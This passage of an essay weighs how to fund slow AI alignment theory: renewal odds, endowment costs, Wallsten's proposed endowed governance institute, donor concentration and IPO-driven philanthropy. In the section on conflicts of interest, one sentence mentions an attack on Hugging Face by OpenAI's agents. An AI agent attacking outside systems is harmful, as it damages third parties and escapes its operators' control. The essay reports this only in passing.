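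Selection and feedback are also harder in a young field. HHMI could find people with a strong record and ask members of the US National Academies to review them. An agent foundations funder may find only one suitable reviewer, and a promising newcomer may have no record that outsiders can judge. Funding every newcomer for seven years to find out who is good would be expensive.

HHMI's two-year phase-down may be the easiest feature to copy. For an institute that spends $10m a year, a similar promise to all its staff could cost at most $20m if it decided to close, and less if people left early. Researchers could then abandon a failed idea, or tell their funder about it, without losing their income within months.

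### From yearly renewal to endowments

A funder can pay for the same seven-year project in several ways.

| Arrangement | What researchers can count on | How a funder can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly renewal | At most 12 months | Stop at the next renewal |
| Multi-year grant | Often three to five years | Wait until the grant ends, unless it has conditions |
| Spend-down fund | Money until an agreed date, if the fund serves one institute | Change the staff or the agenda, if the terms allow it |
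| Endowment | Money indefinitely, if the investments do well | Usually leave it to the institute's board |

A spend-down fund uses up its capital and investment returns by a chosen date, while an endowment tries to keep its capital and spend only the returns.

Frequent renewal puts a long project at risk even when each renewal is likely. If a funder renews 90% of the time, a project that needs six yearly renewals has a 53% chance of lasting seven years. With three-year grants it needs only two renewals, and the chance is 81%. This comparison favours three-year grants a little too much, because funders probably ask harder questions before they promise three years of money. But each renewal also takes up researchers' time and gives them a reason to seek results they can show by then.

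A longer promise requires more money at the start. Suppose an institute needs $10m a year, rising with inflation, and its investments return 4% a year after inflation. To make that payment at the end of every year forever, a donor must provide:

$10m / 0.04 = $250m

For ten years, the cost is:

$10m × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) / 0.04 = about $81m

The difference of $169m is the amount that would grow back to $250m after ten years. It pays for everything from year eleven onwards.

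If researchers' pay rises 2% a year faster than inflation, as it could while AI companies compete for the same people, a permanent institute would need an endowment of $500m rather than $250m. Its investments could also lose value. If a $250m endowment fell to $200m, it could pay out only $8m a year at the same rate, so even a permanent institute may have to dismiss people.

### Is permanence worth it if time is short?

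The earlier model of delay gives a rough answer. As before, *m* is the number of years within which the critical AI system has a 50% chance of arriving. The table shows the sum, over all funded years, of the chance that each year ends before the system arrives.

| Length of promise | Cost today | Expected years of work in time, *m* = 3 | Expected years of work in time, *m* = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
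| 3 years | $28m | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 10 years | $81m | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Permanent | $250m | 3.8 | 34 |

Making a ten-year institute permanent costs another $169m and adds about four months of useful work if *m* is 3, or about 25 years if *m* is 24. A donor who gives both cases equal weight should expect about three times as many useful years from the permanent institute, at about three times the cost. But other people will probably enter the field over time, so the later years are likely to be worth less than the early ones, which favours the ten-year fund.

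The calculation leaves out the capital that an endowment still holds when the critical system arrives. In an emergency, that $250m could pay for a great deal of automated research in a single year, but only if the board may spend the capital as well as the returns. Donors could allow this in the founding documents and describe what would justify it, such as strong evidence that a developer will soon hand alignment research over to AI systems.

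Timelines aside, a permanent institute can make sense because researchers who may have to criticise powerful companies or governments need money that nobody can withdraw afterwards. Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, relied heavily on this argument when he proposed an institute to study AI governance.

### A proposal for an endowed institute

In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) argued that governments lack the basic concepts they need to decide how, or even whether, to govern AI development. His model is the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation where scholars spent about 15 years working out ideas, such as deterrence and second-strike capability, that helped governments think about nuclear weapons.

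He proposed an institute with about 14 resident scholars, many visitors and a budget of roughly $12m a year. An irrevocable endowment would separate the donors from the research. At a 4% real return, the endowment would need to be $300m to cover the budget. The institute would be independent of any university and located away from political capitals. Its scholars would choose their own questions instead of working under programme directors.

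Wallsten cites two organisations as precedents for parts of this design. The Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, has survived independently since 1984 with a small resident faculty and many affiliated researchers. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content, gets its money from an irrevocable $280m trust. The trust makes it harder for Meta to punish the board for an unwelcome decision, though Wallsten notes that the board still depends on a single company.

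Wallsten also says an endowed institute could fail if its staff drift towards easy questions or, without a clear organising problem, work on what is interesting instead of what is important. If the research has not informed a single policy decision, regulation or corporate governance choice after five years, he suggests that the founders revise or abandon the design. Outsiders with no stake in the institute's survival would judge its usefulness.

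An irrevocable endowment makes this hard. Because donors can't take the money back, somebody else must have the power to close the institute, and there must be a rule for where the remaining money goes. The founding documents could give an outside panel that power, but the panel would have much of the influence that Wallsten wanted to keep from donors.

Wallsten says his scholars would not need access to unreleased models, since they would study companies, governments and their incentives. Researchers working on agent foundations or the theory of debate can also do much of their work without such access, so a small endowed institute might suit them well, particularly if it let most of them keep their posts elsewhere, as the Santa Fe Institute does. But work on singular learning theory and heuristic arguments needs experiments, which may become more expensive as models grow, so income that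 only keeps up with inflation could soon buy too little computing.

The five-year test would also be too strict for most theory. Debate would have failed a similar test in 2023, three years before Google DeepMind trained a fairly capable model with it. A fairer test might be whether the work had changed what researchers outside the institute were doing, or ruled out an approach that others thought promising.

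Wallsten expects his institute to need a decade or more. At *m* = 3, there is only a 3% chance that the critical system will take longer than the 15 years RAND needed. He replies that fast progress makes good concepts more urgent, and that $12m a year is a small price compared with lacking them when they are needed. This argument is stronger for governance than for alignment theory, because governments will still have to govern AI after the first critical system arrives, while a theory meant to make that system safe may come too late.

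### The same few donors

Few donors could endow such an institute, and Coefficient Giving is the most obvious one in AI safety. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that it directed more than $1bn in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, wrote that it was on track to give $2bn in 2026. These totals cover every cause it supports and are little guide to its share of AI safety funding. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 budget for charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, mostly in global health, to $1bn.

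It gave Redwood Research $36m in November 2025, is one of FAR.AI's main supporters, and is Resolution's only funder. If it stopped funding alignment theory, Resolution would have no obvious replacement funder.

Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre, that the couple were approaching the rate at which they would spend down their wealth, and that other donors had provided more than $200m in 2025. More donors make Coefficient Giving more secure, but they may do less for AI safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that when Coefficient Giving began offering free advice to large donors, those it had already advised had given more than $300m, mostly to global health. Donors who follow the same adviser may also all stop supporting the same theorist.

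Berger's stated principles should favour theoretical work that takes years to pay off. He told Smith that philanthropy should support work that has a strong ethical case but lacks both majority support among voters and a market that would pay for it. He also wants to build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate. But these are general priorities, and whether theorists benefit depends on which researchers his staff find convincing.

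The OpenAI Foundation could become a second large funder. According to Berger, its priorities overlap considerably with Coefficient Giving's, and one of its main areas is AI resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. It has also hired one of his colleagues to lead its work on using AI against disease. But resilience grants could fund defences against cyberattacks or pandemics and no alignment theory, so theorists turned down by Coefficient Giving would not necessarily find funding at the Foundation.

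### When safety money comes from AI companies

Both organisations may soon have much more to spend. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370bn in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, American philanthropy would gain $37bn, which Berger rounded to $40bn and compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Fortune (2026) cites a similar Forbes figure of about $300bn in new wealth that could reach philanthropy over several years, and puts all US charitable giving in 2025 at $617.2bn. An extra $37bn a year would add about 6% to that total.

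Neither company had listed when Berger's interview came out in September 2026, and Altman has since ruled out an OpenAI listing for that year. Donors may also give away less than 10% a year. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts payout rates closer to the minimum than the maximum. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, and at that rate the $370bn would provide about $18.5bn a year.

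AI safety would get only part of this. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) expected tens of billions of dollars for causes including AI safety and shrimp welfare. Still, if 1% of $37bn went to alignment theory, theorists would have $370m a year, more than twice Resolution's whole grant. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* reports a concern that money will arrive faster than organisations can absorb it. An endowment is one way for an institute to accept money quickly and spend it slowly, but a donor should first be confident that the institute deserves to last.

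The source of the money creates a conflict of interest. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Redwood, for example, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Coefficient Giving is popular with Anthropic's executives, although Berger rejects the idea that it is "the Anthropic Foundation". Redwood's independence would face a harder test if it had to publish a damaging report about Anthropic after Anthropic's shareholders had become its main funders.

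Donors can influence research without threatening anyone. A nonprofit's managers know where its money comes from, and may choose a project that is less awkward for its donors without being asked. Theorists face a milder version of the problem, because a proof about debate rarely lowers a company's share price. A proof that no developer could make a popular kind of AI system safe might lower it.

For slow research, when donors have money to give may matter more than their influence. If AI progress stalls, shares in AI companies will probably fall, and donors who own them will have less to give. But a stall is also when slow theoretical work is most likely to be ready in time, so its funding could collapse just as it became more valuable. If progress is fast, theorists would have plenty of money but perhaps too little time to use it.

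Donors can reduce this risk by selling some of their shares after a listing and investing the proceeds elsewhere. If a donor sells $250m of shares and endows an institute with the cash, the institute's income no longer depends on one company, and the donor can't withdraw the money if the shares fall. A promise to give the same shares over ten years would protect the institute much less. The OpenAI Foundation is less free to diversify, because most of its wealth is its stake in the company whose directors it appoints.

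### Several funders, regrantors and small donors

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* says that having several funders should help FAR.AI survive changes in the funding environment and offer researchers long-term positions. Its main supporters in 2025 were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund.

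These five sources are not fully independent. Wallsten describes CSET as heavily dependent on Coefficient Giving. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, supports the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI is still safer than an organisation with one donor, but counting its funders exaggerates the difference.

Suppose an institute has five equal funders, each with an independent 20% chance of leaving in a given year. The institute has a 67% chance of losing at least one that year, but only a 0.03% chance of losing all five. With a single funder, it would have a 20% chance of losing all its funding. However, having five funders means its leaders spend more time writing applications and replacing donors, and most of the benefit disappears if all five follow the same adviser.

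Regranting increases the number of people who can approve grants, because a donor gives a budget to someone else, a regrantor, who chooses which projects to fund. *Why I funded PIBBSS* is a regrantor's account of giving $25,000 through the platform Manifund to PIBBSS, a nonprofit that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. The regrantor, who helps run a larger training programme called MATS, thought large funders had moved from agent foundations towards applied work. He argues that basic research with a low chance of success is especially valuable if today's main approaches fail or advanced AI takes longer than he expects.

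He also admitted that he didn't really know how to evaluate such speculative research and would prefer to defer to experts. He worried that PIBBSS was moving from unusual ideas to mainstream interpretability, perhaps because funding was easier to find there. Nora Ammann, who had co-founded and led PIBBSS before she joined ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, replied that its theorists needed more contact with experiments. She had seen many attractive theoretical ideas lead nowhere because researchers couldn't tell whether they were making progress.

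Another commenter, Adam Scholl, doubted that scientists such as Darwin or Shannon had relied on immediate feedback from existing systems. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, answered that he would be surprised if Shannon had gained nothing from the practical engineering of his day. They agreed that new fields usually need some feedback from the world, but it may come slowly or in a form that other researchers don't recognise. A regrantor who supports theory has to allow for this without treating every long period without results as a good sign.

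If a theorist costs $150,000 a year, a $25,000 grant pays for two months. Paying one theorist permanently would take $3.75m at a 4% real return, or 150 such grants. Small donors are more useful when a group has lost one grant and is waiting for another, or when a newcomer needs a few months to turn an odd idea into a proposal that a larger funder can assess. The regrantor estimated that people who connect theory with experiment ideally need 12 to 24 months of training, while MATS lasted 10 weeks with an optional four-month extension. To fund the full 12 to 24 months, a regrantor would need a budget that lasts at least as long.
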